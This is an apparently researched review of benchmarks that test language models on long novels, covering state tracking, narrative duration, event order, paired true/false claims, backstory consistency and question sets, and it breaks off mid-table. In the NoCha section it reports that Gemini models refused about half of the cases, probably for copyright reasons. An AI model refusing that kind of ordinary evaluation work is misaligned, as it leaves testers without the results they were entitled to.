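| Model | All questions | Few changes | Moderate | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5% | 80.3% | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.7% | 73.4% | 64.9% | 59.4% |
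| Gemma 3 27B | 61.2% | 70.1% | 60.5% | 56.6% |

Gemma was also tested in TLDM, where its storyworld scores were 0.25 or lower. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but Gemma's 61.2% on questions with known answers makes it less likely that it understood almost nothing of what happened in a novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had a small advantage because it drafted the questions. On a companion set based on artificial stories, the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored six percentage points higher than it did.

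OAKS-N also gives better evidence than TLDM that models lose track. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the text grew longer and was lower on questions that required information from several chunks. Different wording and longer lists of characters cannot explain this, because the model only has to pick an option. Retrieving the 30 most relevant chunks instead of supplying all the text so far made little difference on average.

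Asking the same question repeatedly also shows how a model goes wrong. Some models over-update, changing their answer when nothing relevant has happened. Others under-update, keeping an old answer after the facts have changed. Suppose a novel has ten steps, and Clara is in Leeds for the first four, in Lisbon for the next two and back in Leeds for the last four. A model that always answers "Leeds" under-updates and is right at eight of the ten steps. A model that tracks her moves correctly but twice answers "Halifax" because somebody mentions it over-updates, and is also right at eight. If both answer "Leeds" at the last step, a test that asks only for her last known location can't distinguish them.

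Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 43.8% on the questions in the artificial set that require tracking a single fact. Hamilton and colleagues turned off reasoning for Qwen 3 in TLDM to keep the comparison with other models fair, so Qwen 3's storyworld scores may understate its ability.

### Four levels of state tracking

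Novels mix easy and hard changes, so readers can rarely tell from a wrong answer which kind caused the error. *StateBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, separates them. Each problem is a long series of changes to a few variables, and the model has to work out their final values. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), names the benchmark's four levels after terms from algebra.

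| Level | What a change can do | In code | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a value once and for all | let x = 4 | A date of birth |
| Aperiodic | Replace the old value with a new one | x = 4, later x = 2 | The setting of a thermostat |
| Soluble | Alter the current value | x = x + 5 | The score in a game |
| General finite | Give one variable the value of another | x = y, or swap x and y | A ball under one of five cups that a magician keeps swapping |

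The big step is from the second level to the third. A model can handle the second level by finding the most recent change and ignoring the rest, but the third requires every change, because missing one point makes the final score wrong.

The algebra expresses this by asking what happens when a change repeats. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees twice has the same effect as setting it once. Swapping two cups twice puts them back where they started, so each further swap makes a difference. A system is aperiodic if, for every possible change or series of changes x, there is a number n such that

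xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹

which means that after n repetitions, one more has no effect. No such n exists for swapping cups.

To make the levels comparable, the researchers began with hard problems that mix swaps with ordinary replacements, then made an easier version for each of the other levels. For example, the aperiodic version replaces each swap with a direct statement of the resulting value. All four versions have the same number of variables and make their changes at the same points. Each problem has between 8 and 64,000 changes.

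Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna, did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, they fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Many of the shorter texts in TLDM are at least that long, and these models are more than a year newer than the ones TLDM tested.

The models' design may be part of the reason. Most language models are transformers, which look back over the whole text each time they produce a token. In theory, they should have trouble with long chains of dependent changes. The researchers trained small models of several designs directly on these problems, with up to 256 changes each. The transformers did not fully learn the fourth level, even at the lengths they were trained on. Models that keep a running memory learned it at those lengths, and they handled the first three levels at up to 64,000 changes.

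Presentation also affected scores. Small models without special training scored close to full marks on some first-level problems in one format, but close to chance on the same problems presented as spreadsheet cells. This is another reason to be careful with low scores on any tracking task, including TLDM's.

### Which story situations are harder

Finding a character's last known location is mostly a second-level problem in StateBench's terms. When a novel says that Tom arrived in Halifax, the new location replaces the old one, and his earlier travels don't affect the answer. Finding a birthplace is even simpler and belongs to the first level. If tracking were the only difficulty, models that did well on the second level should be good at listing where characters end up.

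Novels also contain harder changes, such as the third-level case of a character who moves relative to where he already is. If Tom goes up two floors in a dark hotel, comes down one and walks three doors to the left, a reader who misses one of these moves will place him at the wrong door. Mrs. Brown has roughly this problem in Paris.

Fourth-level changes depend on where someone or something else is. In Ai2's example from an imagined mystery, if the book says that John gave Mary the knife, the reader knows at once who has it. But if Edward earlier put a knife in John's backpack, and John now gives Mary the item in his backpack, the reader has to combine the two facts. Similar cases include two guests who swap rooms, a letter sewn into a coat that passes from one owner to another, and a character who sets out to join her brother wherever he is staying.

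A model that does poorly on StateBench may still handle some scenes like these, because a novel usually has a few such changes rather than thousands, and novelists often remind readers where people are. If a later chapter shows Mary in the kitchen holding the knife, a model can recover from having missed how she got it. Harder StateBench problems contain far fewer reminders of this kind.

But novels have difficulties that StateBench leaves out. Its variables keep the same names throughout, and its changes appear in the order they happen. In a novel, the thermostat rule fails after a flashback like the one that takes Clara to Lisbon.

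To test whether a model can handle the harder changes, a tester could mark them while reading and write a multiple-choice question for each. The best point to ask where the knife is would be after John hands it over and before the book mentions it again.

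## Narrative time: how long the story lasts

The time that passes on an average page of a novel fell a hundredfold between the early eighteenth century and the early twentieth, from several days to about thirty minutes. Underwood (2018), in *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes*, measured this with two graduate students, Sabrina Lee and Jessica Mercado, by estimating how much time passes in short extracts from ninety novels.

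The three readers took 16 passages of about 250 words from each book: the first two, the last two and twelve that a computer picked at random from the middle. They averaged the logarithms of the 16 durations so that one passage covering ten years would not outweigh fifteen covering a few minutes each. The correlation between a novel's date and its average log duration was −0.64, a large effect by the usual standards. When they gave less weight to openings and endings, the fall in duration was seventyfold.

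Novels of the same period still differed enormously in pace, and so did pages of the same novel. In *A Journal of the Plague Year*, Defoe covers a week and 388 deaths in one sentence.

### Deciding what counts as time passing

Novels often mention time that does not pass in the scene. If a character remarks that thirty years have gone by like a day, the remark takes a few seconds. The readers needed rules for such cases.

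| What the passage contains | What the readers counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a tale or flashback that starts before the passage and continues after it | The time inside the tale | The monster in *Frankenstein* describes a month of his life: a month, not the hour he spends talking |
| A memory or date that a character mentions in passing | The time it takes to say it | A woman refers to her whole childhood in conversation: a minute or two |
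| A break in the narration | The time skipped | A scene ends and the next begins a week later: a week |

Underwood points out that the first two rules can give different results depending on the size of the extract. The monster's tale runs through several chapters. Someone who had only one of those chapters would count the months it describes, while someone with the whole novel could see where the tale begins and ends, and count the hours he spends telling it. Both would be applying the rules correctly. This complicates TLDM's comparison of a model's answers about chapters with its answer about the whole book.

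There is no right answer to how much time some passages cover. At the start of *Ivanhoe*, Scott moves between a twelfth-century forest and what remains of it in his own day, so a reader could count six hundred years or almost none.

### How closely readers and models agree on a passage

The three readers also estimated how much time passes in the same passages from six of the novels. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.78, and the historical trends based on those estimates matched almost perfectly (0.96 to 0.97). Underwood's *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction* (2023) tested two language models on passages from the study. It reports the agreement between readers as 0.74, calculated on the logarithms of the durations. On a log scale, the step from 15 minutes to an hour is the same size as the step from six hours to a day, because both multiply the time by four. Without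 logarithms, a few passages that cover decades would largely determine the result.

| Estimates compared with a human reader's | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another reader | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 (121 passages) | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (483 passages) | 0.59 |
| Word counting, original readers | 0.49 |
| Word counting, new passages and readers | 0.35 |

The word-counting method predicts a duration from the words in a passage, ignoring their order. Yauney, Underwood and Mimno developed it in 2019, training it on the original readers' estimates. It was accurate enough to reproduce the historical trend across thousands of books, but it would be unreliable for any one passage. Underwood suspects that it scored higher against the original readers because they had compared their estimates for several weeks.

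Underwood gave the models more guidance than TLDM does, instructing them to summarise the passage, reason step by step about the time, convert the answer to minutes and rate their own certainty. Underwood also told them to exclude references to the past or future in dialogue, and gave them four worked examples. In one, a detective in *The Big Sleep* wakes up, looks out of the window, drinks two cups of coffee, washes and dresses, which comes to 75 minutes. In a passage from *Jane Eyre*, the narrator recalls something from when she was six and then describes a week of dreams. GPT-4 correctly left out the childhood memory and answered one week, or 10,080 minutes.

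With 121 passages, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0.57 to 0.77, so GPT-4 may have agreed with the readers as well as they agreed with each other. If a model doubled every duration, each logarithm would rise by the same amount and the correlation would not change, so a tester should also check whether the model's estimates are too long or too short on average.

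Both models are more than three years old, and current ones may well do better. Repeating the test would be cheap, since Underwood estimated that running the whole collection through GPT-4 would have cost $140. More recent work has moved on to related questions. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), for example, examines which of two equally long events feels longer.

### Telling the hour of the day

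A reader can also track the time of day in a story. In *What time is it?*, Kim, Pethe and Skiena (2020), a different group from those behind *FABLES* and OAKS-N, trained programs to predict the hour of a scene. They searched 52,183 novels for phrases such as "two o'clock". About 12% of the books had none, and most of the others had fewer than twenty, so a reader usually has to work out the hour from clues such as breakfast or moonlight.

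Two people independently guessed the time of day at every paragraph of *The Great Gatsby*. Their guesses differed by 1.85 hours on average, and the program's differed from theirs by 2.62 hours. The second figure is slightly low because Kim and colleagues compared the program's guess with whichever person's was closer. Differences are measured around the clock, so 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. are two hours apart and the largest possible error is 12 hours. Random guesses are wrong by six hours on average.

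The program did much better on selected passages than on whole books. When the researchers hid the clock time in a passage and had the program guess it, the average error was about 2.3 hours. When it had to assign an hour to every part of a book, the error rose to 4.23 hours, compared with 6.2 for always answering noon. Passages that mention the time tend to contain other clues to it, while the pages around them often have none. The whole-book figure is rough, because the reference answers were the clock times in the text, including some that characters mention when talking about another day. Models have improved greatly since 2020, but the study suggests that accuracy on passages may not carry over to novels.

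### Why adding up the chapters gives the wrong total

Underwood warns against estimating how long a story lasts by multiplying the time that passes on an average page by the number of pages. TLDM more carefully adds up a model's estimates for each chapter, but the total is right only if each chapter begins when the previous one ended.

Suppose a novel has five chapters, each covering one day, and six months pass between the third and the fourth. Adding up the chapters gives a reference duration of 5 days, but the story lasts about 185. A model that overlooks the six months and answers "5 days" will get full marks, even though the correct answer, "185 days", differs from the reference by a factor of 37.

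In general,

length of the story = sum of the chapters + gaps − overlaps

where the gaps are periods that no chapter covers, and the overlaps are periods that the sum counts more than once. The table applies this to four invented books, each with five chapters of one day.

| Book | Sum of the chapters | From first event to last | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days in a row | 5 days | 5 days | 1 |
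| Six months between chapters 3 and 4 | 5 days | 185 days | 37 |
| Chapter 3 goes back twenty years; the others cover four days in a row | 5 days | about 7,309 days | about 1,460 |
| Every chapter tells the same day from a different character's point of view | 5 days | 1 day | 5 |

In the book with the flashback, four days, the length of the main story, is also a defensible answer. The TLDM question is how much time "elapsed in this narrative", which could mean either. In the book with parallel chapters, the error is in the other direction, and a model that correctly answers one day will lose marks. The invented novel about Clara has both a flashback and a gap. Its chapters add up to little more than Tom's five years at sea, but twenty-five years pass between the sailor's visit and the end.

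Whether the reference includes a gap can depend on how a model reads a single phrase. If chapter four opens with "Six months later", a model reading that chapter alone might add the six months to its answer or count only the day that follows. Both readings are reasonable, but the first gives a total of 185 days and the second a total of 5.

A wrong answer for one chapter can also account for nearly all of the total. In a 27-chapter novel where each chapter covers a day, someone might mention a marriage ten years ago, and the model might answer "ten years" for that chapter. The sum would then be about 3,679 days, with the other 26 chapters contributing less than 1%. Summaries and lists of locations are less affected by such mistakes, because an error about one chapter or character leaves the rest intact.

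A tester could fix most of this by also asking how long after the end of the previous chapter each chapter begins. This jump is negative if the story goes back in time. Adding the jumps to the durations places every chapter on a timeline, and the length of the story is the time from the earliest point to the latest. For the book with a six-month gap, the jumps are 0, 0, 180 and 0 days, and the story lasts 185 days. For the parallel chapters, each jump is minus one day, and the story lasts one day. To answer, the model would usually need two neighbouring chapters, which average about 7,400 tokens together in TLDM. Some jumps will still be impossible to work out from so little text, for instance when a flashback isn't dated until the final chapter.

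Ocal, Singh and Finlayson's *Estimating Narrative Durations* takes a related approach that does not depend on chapters. Their program extracts a timeline of events from the text and combines it with typical durations for those events, drawn from a collection of more than 400,000. This can avoid counting the same scene twice, but typical durations don't help with gaps in which the author describes no events.

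### Relative error and log error

Hamilton and colleagues score the time task by absolute relative error:

relative error = |answer − reference| / reference

This measure treats overestimates and underestimates differently. If the reference is 5 days and the answer is 185, the error is 180/5, or 36. If the reference is 185 days and the answer is 5, the error is 180/185, or 0.97. The error for an underestimate can never exceed 1, while the error for an overestimate has no upper limit.

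Log error avoids this:

log error = |log(answer / reference)|

The two figures differ by a factor of 37, and the log error is the same whichever of them is the reference. In base 2 it is about 5.2, so doubling the smaller figure a little more than five times gives the larger.

Hamilton and colleagues do not explain in the preprint how they convert these errors into scores between 0 and 1. The table shows how much the choice of conversion could affect the scores.

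| Measure | Reference 5 days, answer 185 | Reference 185 days, answer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 36 | 0.97 |
| Log error (base 2) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Score if 1 − relative error, with a minimum of 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Score if 1 / (1 + relative error) | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Under the last rule, a model whose guesses are far too low gets about half marks, so always guessing a very short time would be a good strategy. Someone designing a new test could report the typical factor by which a model is wrong, along with the share of answers within a factor of two. Both measures are easy to understand and treat high and low guesses alike. Neither would fix an error in the reference answers, such as 5 days where the answer should be 185.

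### TLDM's time scores

These are the scores for whole, unaltered texts, again averaged over ten texts in each length group, for models from early 2025.

| Model | Random baseline | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 64,000 | 64,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
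| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27b | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Qwen 3 32b | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | not tested |

Nearly all the scores are well above the baselines, and most models show no clear decline on longer books. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash even scored higher on the longest group of books than on the shortest. Taken at face value, these results would mean that book length matters less for narrative time than for the other tasks.

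But a model can apparently get these scores without following the story. Gemma scored 0.50 on texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the same texts on which its summaries scored below the baseline and its lists of locations scored 0.01. The models also did as well on the time task when given only the title and author. One reason may be that the prompt always gives the number of chapters to cover. A book with more chapters will usually have a larger total when the time is added up by chapter, so a model that allows a day or so per chapter could come fairly close without reading the text. A tester can check this by scoring a formula, such as one day multiplied by the number of chapters. If the formula does as well as the models, their scores are not evidence that they read the book.

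GPT-4.1 is the exception. It was the most consistent model at summarising long novels, but its time score on the longest books was 0.38, barely above its baseline of 0.35. It may have lost track of time, or it may have been marked down for correctly counting gaps between chapters that the reference left out. Checking its answers for those ten novels against the books would show which, and ten is a manageable number to check.

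The preprint also gives two sets of time scores that don't match, and it doesn't explain why. In the table, the average score across models is between 0.51 and 0.58 for each length group. A chart in the appendix shows averages for the same task and the same whole novels, but its scale runs from about 0.78 to 0.88. The chart's scales for summaries and storyworlds roughly match the table, so the problem seems to affect only time. Perhaps Hamilton and colleagues converted errors into scores in two different ways. The abstract of the version they published in March 2026 gives no time scores and does not mention the discrepancy. Anyone comparing a new model with these seven should recompute the old scores with the public code instead of copying them from the table or the chart.

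### The order of events

A single figure for elapsed time does not show where the gaps in a novel's story are or which events happened first. Someone who believed that Clara burned the letter before the sailor gave it to her could still correctly answer "twenty-five years". In NarraBench, Hamilton and colleagues list order separately from duration, with questions such as whether one scene comes before another and whether a story tells its events out of order.

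In some tests, a model has to restore the order of a shuffled text. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025) describes one that uses BookSum, in which the model receives summaries of a novel's chapters in random order and has to rearrange them. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a model sorts the shuffled parts of a long text into the order of events, and its score is the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Random sorting would get about half of them right. These tasks require a model to connect distant parts of a text. However, if the reference answer is the author's original order, a model will lose marks for correctly moving a flashback to when it happened.

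In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) showed people and models two 50-word passages from Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and asked which came first in the text. The 97 people were members of the book website Goodreads who had finished the novel in the previous 30 days and answered from memory. The models, two versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024, had the full text in their context windows.

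Both people and models scored close to chance when the passages were near each other and improved as the distance grew. The models reached at least 70% accuracy on passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, and the larger model was more accurate than people at distances of 16,000 to 24,000 words. *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (2024), which used the same kind of question, reports that people averaged 64% accuracy, rising to 76% for passages more than 25,000 words apart.

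Pink and colleagues then cut the novel into blocks of four sentences, shuffled the blocks and repeated the test on the models. The plot no longer made sense, but accuracy hardly changed, so the models were relying mainly on where a passage stood in the text. The researchers traced much of this ability to one attention head in each model, a small component that draws information from earlier text. Removing its signal about position lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%.

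The result helps explain how models work, but it also means the test does not measure whether a model understands the order of events in a story. In a detective novel, that order differs from the order of telling where it matters most, because the last chapters explain what happened on the night of the murder.

*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the order of events in the story itself, though only on short texts. The researchers wrote 360 narratives themselves, so no model could have seen them before. Each narrative was 130 to 1,279 words long and had between 8 and 78 marked events. For every pair of events, a model had to choose one of thirteen relations from a system that the computer scientist James Allen introduced in 1983. One event can come before another, meet it (end just as the other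 begins), overlap it, start with it, finish with it or happen during it. Each of these six relations has a reverse, and in the thirteenth, both events cover exactly the same time.

The models scored poorly, but the answer format caused much of the apparent failure. The best of the five, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave the right relation for 45% of the pairs, while answering "before" every time would have scored 61%. The models had to write their answers as a large grid, and the program that read the grids discarded any row with one symbol too many or too few. On the remaining pairs, DeepSeek was right 75% of the time, against 59% for always answering "before". The format problem grew with the number of events, which would make this design hard to use on a novel.

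Even the two strongest models had difficulty with flashbacks. DeepSeek's accuracy was 74% when both the narrative and the list of events supplied with it put the later of two events first. It was 91% or 92% when the narrative, the list or both followed the true order. GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern, with 71% accuracy when both reversed the order. These models date from 2026 and the texts were at most a few pages long, so flashbacks in a full-length novel are probably still a problem.

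The study also shows that a model can be consistent without being correct. When DeepSeek labelled one event as before another, it labelled the second as after the first in all but 0.3% of cases, but it was still wrong about a quarter of the pairs it answered. Some of the reference answers may be wrong too, because 32 of the 360 sets contain contradictions and Sakhawat and colleagues have not yet measured how well human annotators agree.

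A simpler design would work for a whole novel. Someone who knows the book picks pairs of events, about half of which the text presents in the reverse of the order they happened, and asks which event in each pair came first. The tester then reports the scores for the two halves separately. For the novel about Clara, one question would be whether she burned the letter before or after the sailor visited her in Lisbon. A model that goes by position in the text will answer "before", because the fire is in chapter one and Lisbon is in chapter two. It would score close to 100% on the pairs that the book tells in order and close to 0% on the others, for an average of about 50%, the same as guessing.

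## Questions and claims that need the whole book

Asking which of two events came first has an advantage over the three TLDM tasks, because someone who knows the book can decide the correct answer before any model sees the question. Several benchmarks also fix the answers in advance, but cover more of the story than the order of events. Hamilton and colleagues asked models for open-ended reports, so they had to compare lists and summaries that differed in wording, length and detail. True-or-false claims avoid that problem, but it is hard to write claims and questions that a model cannot settle from a single sentence in the book, from memory or from the wording of the claim or question.

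### Pairs of true and false claims

*One Thousand and One Pairs* presents NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. The claims in each pair are nearly identical, but one is true and the other false. A model receives a complete book and one claim, explains its reasoning in a paragraph and answers "true" or "false". It judges the other claim separately.

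The NoCha website gives an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a mystery set in an invented world. A character called Nusis has a "reagents key" that came from a wooden chest belonging to Rona. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal the key opens. The false claim is that she can. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the "key" is actually the cure for a poison. Both claims mention the same people and objects, so a model cannot tell which claim is true by checking whether these appear in the book.

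One model's answers about this key show why the researchers used pairs. The model rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key had not come from Rona's chest. It correctly rejected the false claim too, but in that explanation it accepted that the key had come from the chest. A test that scored each claim separately would have given the model one mark out of two, even though its explanations contradict each other.

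The researchers recruited 18 readers on Upwork and five volunteers, three of whom were researchers on the project. The readers chose novels they had already read and wrote claims in pairs, first a true claim and then a false one about the same point, so that settling one would settle the other. About 30% of the pairs include a claim that a model wrote, and some of these claims came from the summaries in *FABLES*. Most readers could write six to ten pairs an hour. The dataset cost $3,330, or about $3.30 per pair, a sixth of the cost of a question in OAKS-N.

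The 67 books average 127,000 tokens. Four are classics, and the other 63 came out in 2023 or 2024. The researchers keep the claims about the new books private, partly so that developers cannot train on them, and publish only a sample about classic novels.

To check the labels, new readers of six of the books labelled 152 claims and agreed with the original labels on 148 (97.4%). This figure is usually quoted as human accuracy on NoCha, but it applies to single claims. If the 152 claims formed 76 pairs and each disagreement was in a different pair, human accuracy on pairs would be 72 out of 76 (94.7%).

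### How pair accuracy works

A model earns credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly:

pair accuracy = pairs with both labels correct / all pairs

If a model is right about a share *a* of the true claims and a share *b* of the false ones, and its errors are independent, its pair accuracy will be about *a* × *b*.

| | True claims right | False claims right | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
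| Flipping a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always answering "true" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% accuracy with independent errors | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| GPT-4o in 2024 | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |

In the published counts, GPT-4o labeled both claims correctly in 344 of 617 pairs, or 55.8%, slightly below the 58.8% expected if its errors were independent. It got both wrong in only 15 pairs. In the other 258, it gave both claims the same label, true in 134 pairs and false in 124. In nearly all the failed pairs, then, it did not tell the claims apart. A model that retains only the general situation might fail in this way, since both claims fit that situation.

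Other models leaned towards one answer. Claude 3 Opus got 82.2% of the true claims right but only 64.7% of the false ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got 59.7% of the true claims and 83.7% of the false ones. On a test with mostly true claims, Claude would have looked much better than Gemini, even though their pair accuracies were almost the same, at 49.4% and 48.1%.

### What made the claims hard

The eleven models in the original study date from mid-2024 or earlier. GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8%, and none of the open-weight models reached the 25% expected from flipping a coin. The commercial models did not all judge the same pairs, because some books exceeded a model's context window and the Gemini models refused to process about half of the cases, probably for copyright reasons. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models judged, GPT-4o scored 58.2%.

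For 121 pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book a person needs to check the claims. The researchers compared the models on these pairs and ran a second test in which GPT-4o received only the 50 excerpts that best matched the words of the claim, about 17% of a book on average.

| Evidence needed | Share of the 121 pairs | Six commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
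| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Many parts of the book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The models did worst on global claims (last row), though the 18-point gap is uncertain because the first row covers only 15 pairs. The last column shows that a small part of a book can contain enough evidence for some global claims. But with only five excerpts, GPT-4o scored 25.9% on global claims, close to chance.

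For the invented novel about Clara, "Clara burned the letter in Leeds" and "Clara burned the letter in Lisbon" make a sentence-level pair, because a model can tell which is true by finding the scene with the fire. "Clara had owned the letter for about twenty years when she burned it" and "Clara had owned the letter for about a week when she burned it" make a global pair, because a model has to connect the fire in chapter one with the sailor's visit in chapter two and notice that the visit happened first.

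A model can label a claim correctly without understanding the story. Three of the researchers read the explanations behind 293 correct labels, for seven books they knew. They found mistakes in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 21.7% of GPT-4o's and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that a character named Grace had asked Levi to help her get rid of a body. But its evidence included a sentence that is not in the book, in which another man grabs her by the neck.

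The commercial models' accuracy also varied by genre, averaging 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. Real-world knowledge may help with the first two, whereas the rules of a fantasy world have to be learned from the novel itself. Irrelevant text also lowered some models' accuracy. When Claude 3 Opus received a whole collection of short stories instead of only the story a claim was about, its pair accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 points.

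Newer models do better on at least part of the benchmark. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported that models had largely solved the public sample. But that sample is about classics, which models likely know from training, so success on it may not carry over to the private claims about newer books. The NoCha website ranks models on pair accuracy and lists how many pairs each one attempted. Both numbers matter, because the accuracy of a model that refuses half of the books isn't directly comparable with that of a model that attempts them all.

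### Does this backstory fit the book?

Yu and colleagues built PRELUDE to make memorisation less useful. A model reads an invented account of a supporting character's life before the novel begins and decides whether the account is consistent with the book. The account is new, so it cannot have been in the model's training data, although the novel may have been.

In one of these backstories, Faria, the old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, travels to Goa and secretly studies an Indian medical text, which makes him an expert on poisons. The annotators labelled this backstory inconsistent because Faria never shows such expertise in the novel and does not speak Hindi. No sentence in the book rules the journey out, so to reject it a reader has to know what Faria does and never does in the whole story. Other items are simpler, such as a backstory in which Eustace Scrubb, from the *Narnia*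 books, was born in London, when the novel gives his birthplace as Cambridge.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the backstories. Four people who had read the books several times labelled 795 of these backstories, for 40 characters in 13 books. Each label took about ten minutes, and the annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.78).

According to Yu and colleagues, 88% of the items require evidence from more than one part of the book. That is the share left after excluding the 94 backstories that a single detail contradicts, so the figure seems to include every backstory that fits the book, even the 164 that have little to do with the plot. Of the 361 inconsistent backstories, 267 (74%) took more than one detail or a sense of the book's style to rule out.

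Three people who had not worked on the labels judged 100 of the items, using books they knew. Yu and colleagues compared these three people with several systems and checked whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound.

| | Correct answer | Correct answer with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the book | 69% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with retrieved passages | 66% | 47% |
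| DeepSeek-R1, without the book | 65% | 47% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, with web search | 63% | 51% |

People led the best model by 13 points on answers and by 28 points or more on reasoning. Part of the second gap arises because each item has only two possible answers. A model that reasoned correctly about 43% of the items and flipped a coin for the rest would get about 72% right, close to Gemini's score. Scoring the items in pairs would have made such guesses less likely to earn credit.

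The models had either no text from the book or 40 retrieved passages of 500 tokens each, so the comparison does not show how well they can read a whole novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the passages (63%) than without them. Yu and colleagues found that models with retrieved passages often rejected a backstory over a minor or debatable inconsistency. Comparing models with people who know the entire story would be fairer if the models had the entire text.

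### Questions written by experts and by models

Other benchmarks use ordinary questions, which can cover more kinds of information than true-or-false claims. NovelQA has 2,305 expert-written questions about 89 novels, according to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025). The questions come in three types: those that need one piece of evidence, those that need several, and those about small details. They cover seven subjects, including plot, character, setting and time.

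A question can require several pieces of evidence without being deep. *One Thousand and One Pairs* cites the NovelQA question "How many times has Bran jumped off and ran?" Answering it requires finding every jump, but not understanding why Bran jumps or what results.

Models can take NovelQA either as multiple choice or by writing their own answers. The written format gives fewer hints, but a judge, usually another model, then has to decide whether "the physician" matches "Dr. Lewis". The instructions in *Storyline Trees*, for example, tell the judge to decide only whether an answer means the same as an acceptable reference answer, not to answer the question from the novel.

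Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *NovelHopQA*, used a model to write questions that require between one and four paragraphs. Their method builds each question in steps:

1. A model picks an important word from the novel, such as a character's name, that occurs at least 50 times.
2. GPT-4o writes a question about one paragraph containing the word.
3. A program adds another paragraph that contains both this word and a second one from the first paragraph.
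4. GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it requires both paragraphs. The process repeats for longer chains.

The result is 4,000 questions on 83 old novels. Models receive excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, not complete books. The table shows average accuracy for seven models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Paragraphs needed | Only those paragraphs | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
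| 1 | 94.2% | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 73.8% | 68.9% |

The researchers removed every question that any model missed when given only the necessary paragraphs, so the lower scores on the excerpts are mostly due to the surrounding text, not to the difficulty of the questions. Accuracy dropped most when a question needed two paragraphs instead of one. If models had found each paragraph independently at the single-paragraph rate of 81.7%, their accuracy on four-paragraph questions at 128,000 tokens would have been about 45% (0.817⁴), but it was 69%. The words the paragraphs share probably help a model that has found one of them find the others.

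However, the events in a chain of paragraphs that share a word do not necessarily cause one another. The checks that Gupta and colleagues describe also focus on the selected paragraphs, so if a later chapter reveals that a character lied in one of them, the reference answer could be wrong for the whole excerpt.

### Using outside pages to write harder questions

A model that writes test questions from a few paragraphs has the same difficulty with long books as the models it is meant to test. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the question writer, DeepSeek-R1, part of a novel's page on Wikipedia or the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, along with matching passages from the book. The page connected events from distant chapters, so the model could write questions about them without making the connections itself. The models taking the test do not see the page.

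This produced 11,584 questions about 103 novels. Du and colleagues then filtered them in three ways. They had a model with web search check the answers, and they used a count of search results to remove questions on obscure points. They then removed every question that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the book. This left 1,124 questions, on which no model scored more than 11.7% without the book.

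The researchers checked 100 of the remaining questions themselves. They judged all 100 answerable but only 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader might score about 95%. GPT-4o graded the models' answers, and its decisions agreed closely with the researchers' (kappa of 0.92).

Du and colleagues compared three ways of giving a novel to a model. In single retrieval, the model receives the three passages most similar to the question, about 1,500 tokens in all. In repeated retrieval, it can search up to eight times before answering. In the third, it receives the full text.

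| Model | Single retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
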